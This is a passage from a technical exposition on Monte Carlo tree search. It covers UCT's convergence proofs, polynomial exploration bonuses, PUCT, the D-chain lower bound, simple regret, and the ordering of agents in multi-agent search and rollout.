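Shah and colleagues trace the error to a lemma that assumes a kind of independence the rewards don't have. They also cite two earlier results that suggest the original claim can't be repaired. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári showed in 2009 that UCB's regret concentrates only polynomially even in an ordinary bandit, and Salomon and Audibert proved in 2011 that no strategy can do better without knowing the number of trials in advance. The 2006 paper therefore did not prove how quickly or how reliably UCT approaches the right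 answer, though none of this means that UCT converges to a wrong one.

### A bonus that grows as a power of the visits

The repair starts from a weaker assumption about each action's average $\bar X_s$ after $s$ tries. For constants $\beta$, $\xi$ and $\eta$, with $\eta$ at least 1/2 and below 1, suppose that

$$P\left(|s\bar X_s - s\mu| \ge s^{\eta} z\right) \le \frac{\beta}{z^{\xi}} \quad \text{for every } z \ge 1.$$

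Now repeat the calculation that produced the UCB1 bonus. If the chance of a miss should be at most $t^{-\alpha}$, set $\beta/z^\xi = t^{-\alpha}$, which gives $z = \beta^{1/\xi} t^{\alpha/\xi}$. Dividing the error $s^\eta z$ by $s$ turns it into an error in the average:

$$\text{bonus} = \frac{\beta^{1/\xi}\, t^{\alpha/\xi}}{s^{1-\eta}}.$$

The logarithm has gone because it came from an exponential bound. To choose the exponents, Shah and colleagues work out what happens one level up. The parent's average satisfies the same kind of inequality, with a new exponent $\eta' = \alpha/(\xi(1-\eta))$. Independent rewards at the bottom of the tree allow $\eta = 1/2$, and $\eta'$ stays at 1/2 if $\alpha = \xi/4$. The bonus is then proportional to

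$$\frac{t^{1/4}}{s^{1/2}}.$$

With a constant of 1, the new rule divides the first 100 visits between A, B and C in almost the same way as UCB1. Its numerator, $t^{1/4}$, overtakes UCB1's $\sqrt{2 \ln t}$ only after about 75 visits. Over a million visits, UCB1 tries B about 2,500 times, while the new rule tries it about 57,000 times. The drawback of returning to unlucky actions more often is that the number of tries of an inferior action now grows as $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $\ln n$.

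In exchange, Shah and colleagues prove that after $n$ runs

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[\hat V_n] - V^*\right| \le \gamma^H \varepsilon_0 + O(n^{-1/2}),$$

where $\hat V_n$ is the estimated value of the root, $V^*$ its true value, $H$ the depth of the tree, and $\varepsilon_0$ the largest error of the function that evaluates the states at the bottom. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a depth of 20 and evaluations that are off by up to 0.5, the first term is about 0.06, and more runs do nothing to reduce it. The second term halves with four times as many runs.

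The theorem assumes a finite set of actions, bounded rewards, a fixed depth and transitions without chance, and its analysis of each node assumes a single best action. Its constants depend on the gap between the best action and the next best, which a planner rarely knows. They also get worse quickly with depth, because the exponent $\alpha$ shrinks by more than a factor of four at each level from the bottom up. For $\alpha$ to exceed 2 at the first level, it must exceed 9 at the second, 37 at the third and 600,000 at the tenth. The proof is still valid, because bounded independent rewards at the bottom satisfy the inequality for any exponent, but the other constants become too large to help decide how many runs a real search needs.

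### Random outcomes, other averages and aversion to risk

The restriction to transitions without chance excludes the sailing problem and most planning for robots. Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*, remove it when each action leads to one of several next states with fixed probabilities. They split every step into two layers: the bandit rule picks an action, then chance picks the next state. Since the chance draws are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their frequencies can differ from the true probabilities. The chance layer leaves the exponents $\eta$ and $\xi$ unchanged but increases $\beta$. For large $\xi$, this increase multiplies the bonus by about $2R$ times the number of possible outcomes, where rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$. With $R = 1$ and three outcomes, that is a factor of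 about six for each level.

Cömer and colleagues ran their experiment on FrozenLake, a small grid world in which moves have random outcomes. In the state next to the goal, the error in the best action's average shrank with more runs and varied less across ten random seeds. This is consistent with the theorem but is a weak test of it, because the hard part of the analysis concerns long chains of decisions. They also suggest computing the constants, and a sufficient number of runs, from an estimate of the gap between the two best actions, but a planner that could estimate this gap well would already have done much of the search. The analysis also assumes fixed probabilities, so it does not cover environments that change during the search, such as those with teammates who are still learning.

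Other work keeps the $t^{1/4}/s^{1/2}$ bonus and changes what the program passes up the tree. Tran, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT*, replace the plain average with a power mean,

$$\hat V = \left(\sum_a \frac{n_a}{n}\, \hat Q_a^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $p$ grows it approaches the maximum. For A, B and C after 100 visits under UCB1, the average is 0.51, the power mean is about 0.53 with $p = 2$ and 0.56 with $p = 8$, and the best action's value is 0.6. The power mean is a compromise between the two estimates that Coulom compared in Go. Tran and colleagues also merge states that different paths reach at the same depth, such as "left then up" and "up then left" on a grid, so both paths add to one set of counts. They prove that, for any fixed $p$ and with random transitions, the error at the root is of order $n^{-1/2}$,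 measured against the best value achievable within the search depth.

Records for the same state stay separate at different depths because the state's value can depend on how many steps remain. A robot with two steps left may not have time to fetch a crate that it could easily fetch with ten, so pooling the records would mix two different values. Pooling saves memory and shares more samples, but it can leave an error that more runs do not remove.

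Dam (2025), in *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search*, adapts the same combination of power mean and polynomial bonus to continuous actions, such as steering angles, and proves a convergence rate slightly slower than $n^{-1/2}$. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) extends the convergence argument for this combination to robust planning, where the planner plans for the worst of several possible models of the world.

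*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) minimizes $\frac{1}{b}\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{bZ}]$ instead of expected cost, where $Z$ is the total cost and $b$ sets the aversion to risk. An even chance of a cost of 0 or 1 has an expected cost of 0.5, but with $b = 3$ it counts as about 0.79. In the paper's analysis of a single choice, the polynomial bonus still gives an error of order $n^{-1/2}$ after $n$ runs, but multiplied by $e^{2bR}$. For $b = 3$ and $R = 1$ this factor is about 400, and offsetting it in the bound would take about 160,000 times as many runs.

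### PUCT

The programs that made tree search famous after 2016 use neither of these bonuses. AlphaGo and its successors choose the action with the highest

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a},$$

where $P(a)$ is the prior, the probability that a neural network gives to action $a$ before the search has tried it. Weichart describes this rule, PUCT, as the de facto standard.

In the example with 10 visits and $c = 1$, equal priors give scores of about 0.75 for A, 0.76 for B and 0.73 for C. Priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 change the scores to 0.92, 0.66 and 0.36, so the program chooses A. If the network favours C instead, with priors of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, C scores 1.46 and the program chooses it. The prior therefore determines where the early runs go, which is useful in Go, where a good network can direct the search to a few of the 200 or so legal moves.

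The formulas also differ in how they treat an action that the program has stopped trying. The following table shows the bonus of an action that stays at 10 visits while its parent's count grows.

| Parent's visits | UCB1 | $t^{1/4}/s^{1/2}$ | PUCT, $c = 1$, prior 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 1.36 | 3.2 | 0.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.66 | 10 | 9.1 |

PUCT's bonus starts small, so the program can ignore an action with a low prior for a long time, but the bonus grows much faster than UCB1's and eventually makes the program try the action again. It also falls faster with each visit, because the formula divides by the visit count rather than its square root. For an action with 100,000 of a node's one million visits, UCB1 gives a bonus of about 0.017 and PUCT about 0.001.

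AlphaGo's developers presented PUCT as a variant of an earlier bandit rule with priors, but according to Weichart they never published a complete proof, and researchers generally assume that they found its form by experiment. Shah and colleagues observe that PUCT's bonus resembles their own, since both grow as a power of $t$. But their theorem doesn't cover PUCT, because the theorem requires $\eta$ to be at least 1/2, and dividing by $s$, as PUCT does, corresponds to $\eta = 0$.

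A justification of a different kind came in 2020 from Grill and colleagues, whose argument Weichart builds on. They showed that PUCT's visit shares approximately solve an optimization problem. The shares maximize the average value of the actions minus a penalty for departing from the prior, and the weight of the penalty is

$$\lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With three actions and $c = 1$, the weight falls from about 0.10 after 100 visits to 0.01 after 10,000, so the search gradually replaces the network's opinion with its own evidence. This explains what PUCT is doing with a given set of values. It doesn't show how fast those values become accurate in a deep tree.

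Weichart reverses the argument to add priors to other bandit rules, including UCB-V. In the UCB-V version of PUCT, each action's measured standard deviation scales the main part of the bonus, and a smaller logarithmic term increases the bonus for actions with few visits. This version matched or beat ordinary PUCT across several benchmarks without extra computation, and changing an existing program to use it takes about three lines of code.

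### A chain that defeats the bonus

A search can be guaranteed to converge and still take longer than the age of the universe to do so. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) demonstrates this with a simple problem that later work calls the D-chain. At each of $D$ steps, the agent can stop or continue. The reward for stopping is $1 - 1/D$ at the first step, $1 - 2/D$ at the second, and falls to 0 at the last. Only an agent that continues every time receives 1. With $D = 4$, the stopping rewards are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so the path to the reward of 1 looks worse at every step.

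Their original proof contained a mistake for rewards between 0 and 1, which *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected. The argument uses the polynomial bonus and concerns the first run that reaches the end of the chain. Here $m_d$ is the number of earlier runs that continued at least $d$ times.

On this run the program chooses to continue at every node. Take the node after $d-1$ continuations. Stopping there has an average of exactly $1 - d/D$. The runs that continued have all stopped later, so their average is at most $1 - (d+1)/D$. Continuing is therefore behind by at least $1/D$, and it can win only if its bonus makes up the difference:

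$$\sqrt{\frac{\sqrt{m_{d-1}}}{m_d}} \ge \frac{1}{D}.$$

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

$$m_{d-1} \ge \left(\frac{m_d}{D^2}\right)^2.$$

So if a node needs $n$ visits, the node above it needs at least $(n/D^2)^2$. For example, when $D = 40$, $D^2 = 1{,}600$. If a node needs 10 million visits, the node above it needs at least 39 million, the next about 600 million, the next 140 billion and the next 7.5 quadrillion.

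The squaring has no effect while the counts are small, because the division by $D^2$ cancels it. Near the end of the chain the proof uses a weaker fact. Since continuing has the lower average, it needs at least as large a bonus as stopping, and so it cannot have had more visits. Each node therefore has at least twice as many visits as the next one along the chain. Once this doubling has brought a count to $2D^4$, the squaring takes over. Together they show that the number of runs before the search first finds the best reward is at least

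$$2^{\,2^{\lfloor D - 2 - 4\log_2 D\rfloor}}.$$

For $D = 25$ the formula gives only $2^{16}$, or 65,536, which is fewer than the $2^{25}$ leaves of a full binary tree that deep. (Orseau and Munos print $2^{1024}$ for this case, which is more than their formula yields.) Applying the doubling and squaring steps directly gives a better bound of about $2^{41}$, or 3 trillion runs. For $D = 40$ the formula gives $2^{65536}$, a number with almost 20,000 digits, while checking every leaf would take $2^{40}$ runs, or about a trillion.

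The original UCB1 bonus does even worse. The same argument gives $m_{d-1} \ge e^{m_d/(2D^2)}$, so the counts grow exponentially from each node to the one above it instead of squaring. At $D = 16$, the doubling step requires 16,384 visits to the first node after the root. The root then needs at least $e^{32}$ visits, or about 79 trillion, although the full tree has only 65,536 leaves. PUCT has a similar bound to the polynomial bonus if both actions have the same prior. With $D = 20$ and $c = 4$, so that $c$ times the prior is 2, the bound is $2^{256}$ runs.

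This failure does not contradict the theorem of Shah and colleagues, since the constant in their $O(n^{-1/2})$ can be as large as it needs to be. The chain shows that UCT can take an extremely long time to find the best action, but on this problem the action it chooses instead is nearly as good. An agent that stops at once on the 40-step chain receives 0.975, only 0.025 less than it would receive by reaching the prize.

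A program can avoid the bound quite easily when the problem has no randomness. Orseau and Munos note that the proof fails for a search that never visits the same final state twice. Such a search marks each stopping point as solved after one visit and reaches the end of the chain within $D + 1$ runs. They add that this would not help in an infinite tree with no final states. It also wouldn't work with random rewards, because one visit wouldn't settle a branch's value. An informative prior can also avoid the bound. The bound for PUCT relies on equal priors, and a network that strongly favours continuing can take the search straight down the chain. A network that has learned to favour the larger immediate reward would make the search perform worse.

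Coquelin and Munos also tried making the bonus large enough to cover the bias at every node. In a tree ten levels deep, this multiplies the main part of the bonus one level below the root by almost 5,000. The worst-case bound on regret is then exponential in the depth, which is far better than the bounds above. But the search also samples both of the root's actions almost equally for a time that grows exponentially with depth, even if one branch contains only zeros and the other only ones. Ordinary UCT would distinguish the two within a few dozen runs. A builder who expects the outcomes within most branches to be similar, as in Go, has good reason to accept the risk of the smaller bonus.

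### Only the final move counts

Domshlak and Feldman object to the bandit rule itself. UCB1 limits the total reward lost over all trials, which suits a doctor whose trials are treatments of real patients. A planner's trials are simulations, so a poor choice in one wastes only computing time, and the quality of the final action is what matters. Researchers measure that quality by simple regret, the reward lost by taking the recommended action once and acting optimally afterwards.

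The two aims require different ways of dividing the runs. To decide whether A is better than B, a planner needs accurate averages for both, and UCB1 gives B only about 2,500 of a million visits. If each reward is 0 or 1, the standard error of B's average is about 0.01. Equal sampling would give B 333,333 visits and a standard error below 0.001. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz proved in 2011 that UCB1's simple regret falls only as a power of the number of trials, while other rules can make it fall exponentially.

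Equal sampling throughout a tree would bring back the problem of moves X and Y, where the average over all replies hides the one that matters. Domshlak and Feldman's alternative, BRUE, avoids this by separating exploration from estimation. Each run takes random actions down to a switching depth, then the actions that look best from there on. The program uses the result to update only the action taken at the switching depth, which changes from run to run. Random choices higher up therefore never lower the estimates. BRUE has no constant to tune, and its simple regret falls exponentially with the number of runs.

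BRUE's designers tested it against UCT on the sailing problem, with grids of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20, but without the nearly correct evaluations that had helped UCT in 2006. BRUE soon overtook UCT, and a refined version called BRUE_IC was ahead from the start. UCT did about as well as a plain search that samples continuations without building a tree. On five problems from a 2011 planning competition, with an average of five seconds of planning time, BRUE_IC came first on all five, and UCT again scored roughly the same as the plain search. BRUE's own designers ran these tests, and the problems have so many possible successors that any search can only look a few steps ahead. Still, the results are a good reason not to choose UCT merely because it is popular.

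Domshlak and Feldman concede that UCT improves from the first runs and that, in the sailing tests, it sometimes found a reasonable move before the basic version of BRUE did. For this reason, they regard the D-chain result as mostly of theoretical interest. They also argue that additions such as RAVE contributed more to successful programs' performance than the UCB1 rule did. This fits the finding that MoGo played best without the bonus when it used RAVE.

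Total regret also matters below the root, because runs that try bad actions distort the average that a node passes to its parent. It is therefore reasonable to explore more evenly at the root, where the program must compare the actions, and to concentrate on good actions further down. Tolpin and Shimony's 2012 method does this by using a partly random rule at the root and UCT below it.

In the AlphaZero family, the search produces training data as well as a move. The network learns to predict the visit counts and the value of a position, so the way the search divides its runs determines the prior that guides the next search.

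## Letting agents choose one after another

UCT assumes a single decision-maker, but a team can use it if its members choose their actions in turn and then act together. Suppose a program controls eight robots with three possible actions each. It fixes an order, chooses an action for the first robot, then chooses one for the second given what the first will do, and so on to the eighth. The robots all move at once after the program has chosen all eight actions.

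Zhao and colleagues picture the agents' successive choices as a small search tree inside each time step. The root is the current state, a node at depth $i$ stands for the actions of the first $i$ agents, and a leaf is a complete joint action. When the agents carry out that joint action, the environment returns a reward and a new state, which is the root of the next tree.

With eight agents and three actions each, one pass from the root to a leaf compares $8 \times 3 = 24$ options, while a program that compares whole joint actions has $3^8 = 6{,}561$. Each decision takes less computation, but there are still 6,561 leaves to explore. If only one leaf gives a reward and the others don't help locate it, even a program that never repeats a leaf needs 3,281 passes on average to reach it.

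Bertsekas (2019), in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, explains why the best joint action stays the same when agents choose one after another. He treats a half-finished decision as an artificial state. From state $x$, the first agent's action $u_1$ leads at no cost to the state $(x, u_1)$, the second agent's action $u_2$ leads to $(x, u_1, u_2)$, and the last agent's action triggers the real transition. Every joint action remains possible at the same cost. The program compares fewer actions at each state but has many more states. With eight robots, each real state now contains 3,280 decision points.

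### Two robots that mirror each other

A program can count visits in this tree in two ways. The independent count $N_i(s, a_i)$ is the number of times agent $i$ has taken action $a_i$ in state $s$, whatever the other agents did. The conditional count $N(s, a_{<i}, a_i)$ includes only the times when the preceding agents had chosen the actions $a_{<i}$. Applying UCT to the tree over agents means using conditional counts, so agent $i$'s bonus is

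$$c\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N(s, a_{<i})}{N(s, a_{<i}, a_i)}}.$$

The program can get all of these counts from one table of joint actions by adding up the entries that begin with the same choices.

To see why the condition matters, suppose two robots leave a loading bay at the same time, each through the left door (L) or the right door (R). The team earns 1 if they use different doors, 0.4 if both use L and 0.2 if both use R. Both robots use UCB1, receive the team's reward and choose L when the two actions are tied.

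With independent counts, the robots start with identical numbers and therefore make the same choice. They receive the same reward and credit it to the same action, so their numbers stay identical and they never use different doors. A larger exploration constant doesn't help, because it changes both robots' choices in the same way. Noise in the reward doesn't help either if both robots receive the same noisy reward.

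With conditional counts, the second robot keeps separate records for when the first robot goes left and when it goes right. The first four passes are then as follows, with the first robot's door written first.

| Pass | Independent counts | Reward | Conditional counts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L, L | 0.4 | L, L | 0.4 |
| 2 | R, R | 0.2 | R, L | 1 |
| 3 | L, L | 0.4 | R, R | 0.2 |
| 4 | R, R | 0.2 | L, R | 1 |

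On the second pass, the second robot has not yet tried either door after the first robot chose R, so it takes L. On the fourth pass, the first robot returns to L because it has tried that door only once, and the second robot now tries R. The robots have then tried all four pairs once, and on the fifth pass they choose L, R again because that pair gave a reward of 1.

Random tie-breaking can also lead the robots to choose different doors, but in this example it works only half the time. If they pick different doors on the first pass, they discover the reward of 1 at once. If they pick the same door, both try the other door next. From then on, L has an average of 0.4 and R an average of 0.2, and exact ties do not recur, so the robots always choose the same door as each other. A program could treat nearly equal scores as ties, which would give the robots more chances to choose differently.

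Giving the robots different preferences among tied actions still leaves some combinations untried. If the first prefers L and the second prefers R, they always use different doors and never learn what happens when they share one. That does no harm here, but they would miss the only good reward if it came from sharing. Different starting estimates, or priors, are more useful when they reflect real knowledge, such as which robot stands nearer to which door. Occasional random actions also work. When one robot deviates, both receive the reward of 1, but one credits it to L and the other to R, so their averages then differ.

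Independent counts don't record which combinations the team has tried, and perfect mirroring is an extreme case of this problem. Suppose each robot has used each door 50 times in 100 passes. They may have tried all four pairs 25 times each, or two of the pairs 50 times each and the other two never. The independent bonus is about 0.43 in either case. With eight robots and three actions each, every independent count can be above zero after the team has tried only three of the 6,561 joint actions.

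Zhao and colleagues tested the difference in a game of this size. In each run, one joint action gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and all the others gave the same reward with a lower probability of 0, 0.4 or 0.8, depending on the version. Over 50 runs, agents with conditional counts quickly settled on the best joint action in all three versions. They did almost equally well whether their average rewards were also conditional or ignored what the other agents did. When the counts also ignored the other agents, the team was slow to find the best joint action and its results varied widely from run to run. The game has only one step and no hidden information, so it favours methods that work through the combinations systematically. Still, the results show that the counts have to be conditional to direct the search, while averages that ignore the other agents may be good enough.

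### Decoupled UCT

Independent counts were in use in game-playing programs well before this work on teams. In the variant called decoupled UCT, which Bošanský, Lisý and colleagues (2016), in *Algorithms for Computing Strategies in Two-Player Simultaneous Move Games*, describe as the most common choice for such games, each player has its own averages and counts at every node. Player $i$ chooses the action with the highest

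$$\bar{X}_{a_i} + C_i\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_s}{n_{a_i}}},$$

where $n_s$ is the number of visits to the node, and no player's choice depends on what the others are choosing. The tree below the node still has a separate branch for each joint action, so the program knows which state comes next. It pools only the statistics that guide the choice.

Pooling saves a lot of memory. For eight agents with three actions each, decoupled UCT needs 24 counts per state, while a full set of conditional counts has 9,840. Pooling can also work well in practice. CadiaPlayer, which used a UCB rule for each player in a single tree, ranked first from 2007 to 2009 and again in 2012 in a competition where programs play unfamiliar games after receiving the rules.

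Bošanský and colleagues found the same mirroring between opponents. In their example, the row player receives 0 or 1 in the top row and −1 or 0 in the bottom row, and the column player receives the opposite amounts. The best play for both is the top-left cell. If both programs break ties in favour of the first action, they cycle between the top-left and bottom-right cells forever. Both players receive 0 in each of these cells, so neither discovers that its first action is better. Random tie-breaking solves the problem quickly in this game, because the averages on the diagonal are always equal and exact ties recur. The two robots at the loading bay can't rely on this, because one of their shared doors gives a higher reward than the other.

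### A leader that cannot see its follower

With conditional counts, the last agent to choose has an ordinary bandit problem, because nothing remains undecided after its choice. Earlier agents have a harder problem, because the average rewards for their actions shift as later agents learn. At the loading bay, the first robot's average for L was 0.4 after one try, although L is worth 1 once the second robot has learned to respond with R. UCT has to deal with the same drift deeper in an ordinary search tree.

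*Decentralized Cooperative Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Information Structure* (Kao, Wei and Subramanian, 2021) works out how much larger the first agent's bonus should be. In its setting, a leader has $A$ actions and a follower has $B$. The leader chooses first, the follower sees that choice and responds, and both receive the same reward. The leader never sees the response. One motivating example is a radio network in which a primary user chooses how to use the available resources and a secondary user fits its transmissions around that choice.

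The leader therefore cannot distinguish, from a low reward alone, between a bad action of its own and a good action to which the follower responded badly. This ambiguity disappears with time if the follower learns, so the leader only has to wait long enough before it gives up on an action.

The follower runs a separate bandit algorithm for each action of the leader, which amounts to using conditional counts. Write $\mu_{a,b}$ for the mean reward of a pair, and $\mu_a^*$ for the mean when the follower gives its best response to $a$. Kao and colleagues assume that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the follower's regret over the $n_a$ times the leader has chosen $a$ is at most

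$$\sqrt{\kappa B\, n_a \log(T/\delta)},$$

where $T$ is the total number of steps and $\kappa$ is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the follower's algorithm. Several standard bandit algorithms satisfy this. Dividing by $n_a$ gives the follower's average regret, which is how far the leader's average for $a$ falls short because of bad responses. The leader adds exactly this amount to its bonus, and chooses the action with the highest

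$$\bar{X}_a + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa B \log(T/\delta)}{n_a}} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log(T/\delta)}{n_a}}.$$

The last term covers ordinary noise, as in UCB1.

Without the extra term, the leader's estimate for an action can fall below the action's true value. Suppose action X gives a reward of 1 if the follower picks the right one of ten responses, and 0 otherwise. After the follower has tried each response once, X has an average of 0.1. If the leader has also tried another action ten times, the UCB1 bonus for X is $\sqrt{2 \ln 20/10}$, or about 0.77, for a total of 0.87. The true value of X is 1, so the estimate is no longer optimistic, and the argument for UCB1's guarantee fails. With $\kappa = 1$, a million steps and $\delta = 0.01$, the extra term alone is about 4.3 at this point, more than four times the 0.9 gap between X's average and its true value.

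The proof has three parts. First, the extra term and the noise term together make the leader's estimate for its best action at least as high as that action's true value $\mu^*$, apart from rare misses. The leader picks the action with the highest total, so the total of the action $a$ that it actually picks is at least $\mu^*$ as well. The regret of a step is therefore at most

$$(\bar{X}_a - \mu_a^*) + (\mu_a^* - \mu_{a,b}) + \text{bonus}_a.$$

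Second, the first bracket can be positive only through noise, because no response by the follower has a mean above $\mu_a^*$. The second bracket is the follower's regret, which the assumption limits. Third, the bonuses must not add up to too much. Over the $n_a$ visits to an action, the sum $1 + 1/\sqrt{2} + \dots + 1/\sqrt{n_a}$ is at most $2\sqrt{n_a}$, and over all $A$ actions these sums come to at most $2\sqrt{AT}$. Multiplying by $\sqrt{\kappa B \log(T/\delta)}$ gives

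$$\text{Reg}(T) = O\left(\sqrt{ABT \log(T/\delta)}\right).$$

Even a single agent that saw everything and chose among all $AB$ pairs could do no better than $\sqrt{ABT}$ in the worst case, so the leader's limited view worsens this bound very little. Unlike the players in Chang, Jafarnia-Jahromi and Jain's method, the leader doesn't have to repeat the other agent's calculations. It needs only $B$ and a guarantee on how fast the follower learns.

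The logarithm contains $T$, the planned number of steps, instead of the number of steps so far. This restricts the method to tasks whose length the agents know in advance. But it also keeps the agents from returning too rarely to actions that gave unlucky results, the problem that undermined the 2006 proof for UCT.

If the follower's own regret grows only logarithmically, so does the team's. Kao and colleagues show that the leader stops choosing an action with gap $\Delta$, apart from rare misses, once it has tried it

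$$\frac{(16\kappa B + 64c^2)\log(T/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

times. With ten responses, a gap of 0.5, a million steps and both constants set to 1, this comes to about 16,500 tries. UCB1's guarantee for a lone agent with the same gap allows about 446. The factor $B$ is the price of giving the follower time to find the best of its $B$ responses.

The result extends to one leader with many followers. Each follower affects and sees only its own reward, while the leader sees the average. $B$ then becomes the average number of actions per follower.

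### Longer chains and repeated decisions

With more than two agents, every agent except the last has to wait for a whole chain of others to learn. Kao and colleagues analyse $D$ agents with $A$ actions each, where each agent sees the choices of those before it. Agent $d$'s bonus is

$$C_d\sqrt{\frac{A^{D-d}\log(A^D T/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is its conditional count. The constants follow the rule $C_d = 6C_{d+1} + 8$, counting back from a last constant of at least 2.

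For eight robots with three actions each, the last robot's bonus has a multiplier of 2. The first robot's constant is 1,007,768, and a factor of $\sqrt{3^7}$ raises its multiplier to about 47 million. This bonus is impractical because the first robot would choose almost uniformly for longer than any realistic training run. The regret bound grows with $\sqrt{A^D T}$. Its exponential growth in the number of agents is unavoidable because the 6,561 joint actions may have completely unrelated rewards, but the huge constants come from the method of proof. A builder can still give larger bonuses to agents that choose earlier and find the sizes by experiment. COE, in contrast, uses one constant for all agents.

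A program that trains the whole team in a simulator can observe how the other robots respond to the first robot's action, so it can value that action by the best response found so far instead of by the average over all responses. Kao and colleagues' leader can't observe the responses, so it has to rely on an average. The best-response value would be too high at first, as the maximum was in Coulom's Go measurements.

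Teams usually face a series of decisions. In a Markov decision process with $H$ steps, the leader's results depend on how well the follower responds now, and the follower's results depend on what the leader will do in later steps. Each agent would then need an extra bonus to account for the other's learning at every later step. Kao and colleagues found that these bonuses make the regret bound grow with $(AB)^{H/2}$, which is about a million when each agent has two actions and there are 20 steps.

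Their solution is to have the follower plan for both agents. The follower sees both actions, so it can estimate the value $Q^2(s,a,b)$ of every pair in every state, and it assumes that in future steps both agents will choose the best pair. It then plays its own part of that plan, even if the leader deviates. The leader keeps a simpler estimate $Q^1(s,a)$ with a bonus larger by a factor of $\sqrt{SB}$, where $S$ is the number of states. The proof rests on one inequality:

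$$Q^1(s,a) \ge \max_b Q^2(s,a,b).$$

The leader must always be at least as optimistic as the follower, so the two agents use different learning rules. The leader's estimates fall more slowly than the follower's, which keeps the leader exploring while the follower finds its best responses.

The resulting regret over $T$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{H^7S^2ABT}$, up to logarithmic factors, and the best known lower bound is $\sqrt{H^2SABT}$. Both grow at the same rate with the numbers of actions and episodes, but for 10 steps and 100 states they differ by a factor of about 3,000. Kao and colleagues are unsure whether the extra $\sqrt{S}$ is necessary. Both agents must also see the full state, and the robots in separate aisles do not.

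### Agent-by-agent rollout and the choice of order

Bertsekas uses the same ordering of agents in a method with no exploration bonus. The method starts from a base policy, which is any simple rule that tells every agent what to do, and improves on it by simulation. He calls this procedure rollout, a term that can also refer more narrowly to the last stretch of a simulated run.

Ordinary rollout tries every joint action once from the current state, lets all agents follow the base policy afterwards, and picks the joint action with the best simulated result. With eight robots and three actions each, it evaluates 6,561 joint actions. In the agent-by-agent version, the first agent compares its three actions while the other seven follow the base policy. The second agent then compares its three actions with the first agent's choice fixed and the remaining six agents still following the base policy.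 The program makes one pass through the agents, evaluating 24 alternatives in total.

Bertsekas proves that the new policy is no worse than the base policy in any state. The first agent can always keep its base action, so its choice cannot make the expected result worse. The second agent chooses with the first agent's choice fixed and can also keep its base action, and the same holds for each later agent. The proof extends this argument to the whole task by working backwards from the last time step. It still holds if the order of the agents changes at every step, and the program may also try several orders and keep the best result.

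In one of his examples, a team of spiders chases a fly on a grid, and each spider has up to five moves. With ten spiders there are almost ten million joint moves, but the agent-by-agent version compares only 50. The base policy sends each spider along the shortest path to the fly. In sample computations, both versions of rollout performed about equally well and much better than the base policy. The spiders tried to encircle the fly instead of running straight at it. *Multiagent Rollout with Reshuffling for Warehouse Robots Path Planning* (2022) notes that nobody knows in general whether ordinary rollout, which needs far more computation, gives a better policy than the agent-by-agent version.

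However, agent-by-agent rollout can fail to improve on the base policy even when a better joint action exists. Take the two robots and the heavy crate, with a base policy under which both carry parcels and the team earns 0.4. If the first robot switches to lifting while the second carries, the team earns 0.2, so the first robot keeps carrying. The second robot makes the same comparison and also keeps carrying. Reversing the order changes nothing, and the team never finds the reward of 1 for lifting together. Comparing all four joint actions would find it. Bertsekas calls such a policy agent-by-agent optimal and suspects that it is unlikely to arise in practice, because base policies are usually simple. But "carry the nearest parcel" is a very simple base policy, and the same problem seems likely in any task where several agents have to change their behaviour together.

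UCT on the tree over agents escapes this trap because it does not hold the second robot to a base policy. The bonus makes the first robot try lifting, and the conditional counts then make the second robot try both of its actions. Once the second robot has learned to lift too, the first robot's average for lifting rises towards 1. This requires many more simulations, and far more still when there are more robots.

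Each agent also has to know what the agents before it chose. Bertsekas gives an example with two agents, each choosing 0 or 1. The cost is 0 if they choose differently, 1 if both choose 0 and 2 if both choose 1, and the base policy has both choosing 0. If the second agent knows that the first has switched to 1, it stays at 0 and the cost falls to 0. If it doesn't know, both agents switch to 1, each expecting the other to stay at 0, and the cost rises to 2. The agents mirror each other as in the loading bay, but this time the team ends up worse off than under the base policy. Bertsekas suggests that where agents have little effect on one another, only those in the same group, such as robots working close together, may need to coordinate.

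In UCT, the order in which agents choose does not change which joint action is best, and Kao and colleagues' worst-case bound is the same whichever of two agents chooses first. The order can still affect how quickly the team learns, because the first agent's rewards drift the most while the later agents are learning. It seems sensible to start with an agent whose action can be judged fairly well before the others have learned to respond. Bertsekas similarly suggests that the spiders closest to a fly could choose first.

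### Why order matters between opponents

In a team, choosing the best first action given the best second action leads to the best pair, and so does starting with the other agent:

$$\max_{a}\max_{b} R(a,b) = \max_{b}\max_{a} R(a,b).$$

When the agents are opponents, one of these maxima becomes a minimum, and the order in which they choose can change the result. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 if the two coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If both choose secretly, the player who wants a match can expect 0.5. That player always wins if it chooses second and sees the other coin, and always loses if it has to show its coin first.

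Bošanský and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games, letting a player choose second gives it a value at least as high as in the simultaneous game, even over many rounds. They therefore solve the game in both orders to get a lower and an upper bound on the simultaneous game's value. If the bounds are equal, the program has the exact value.

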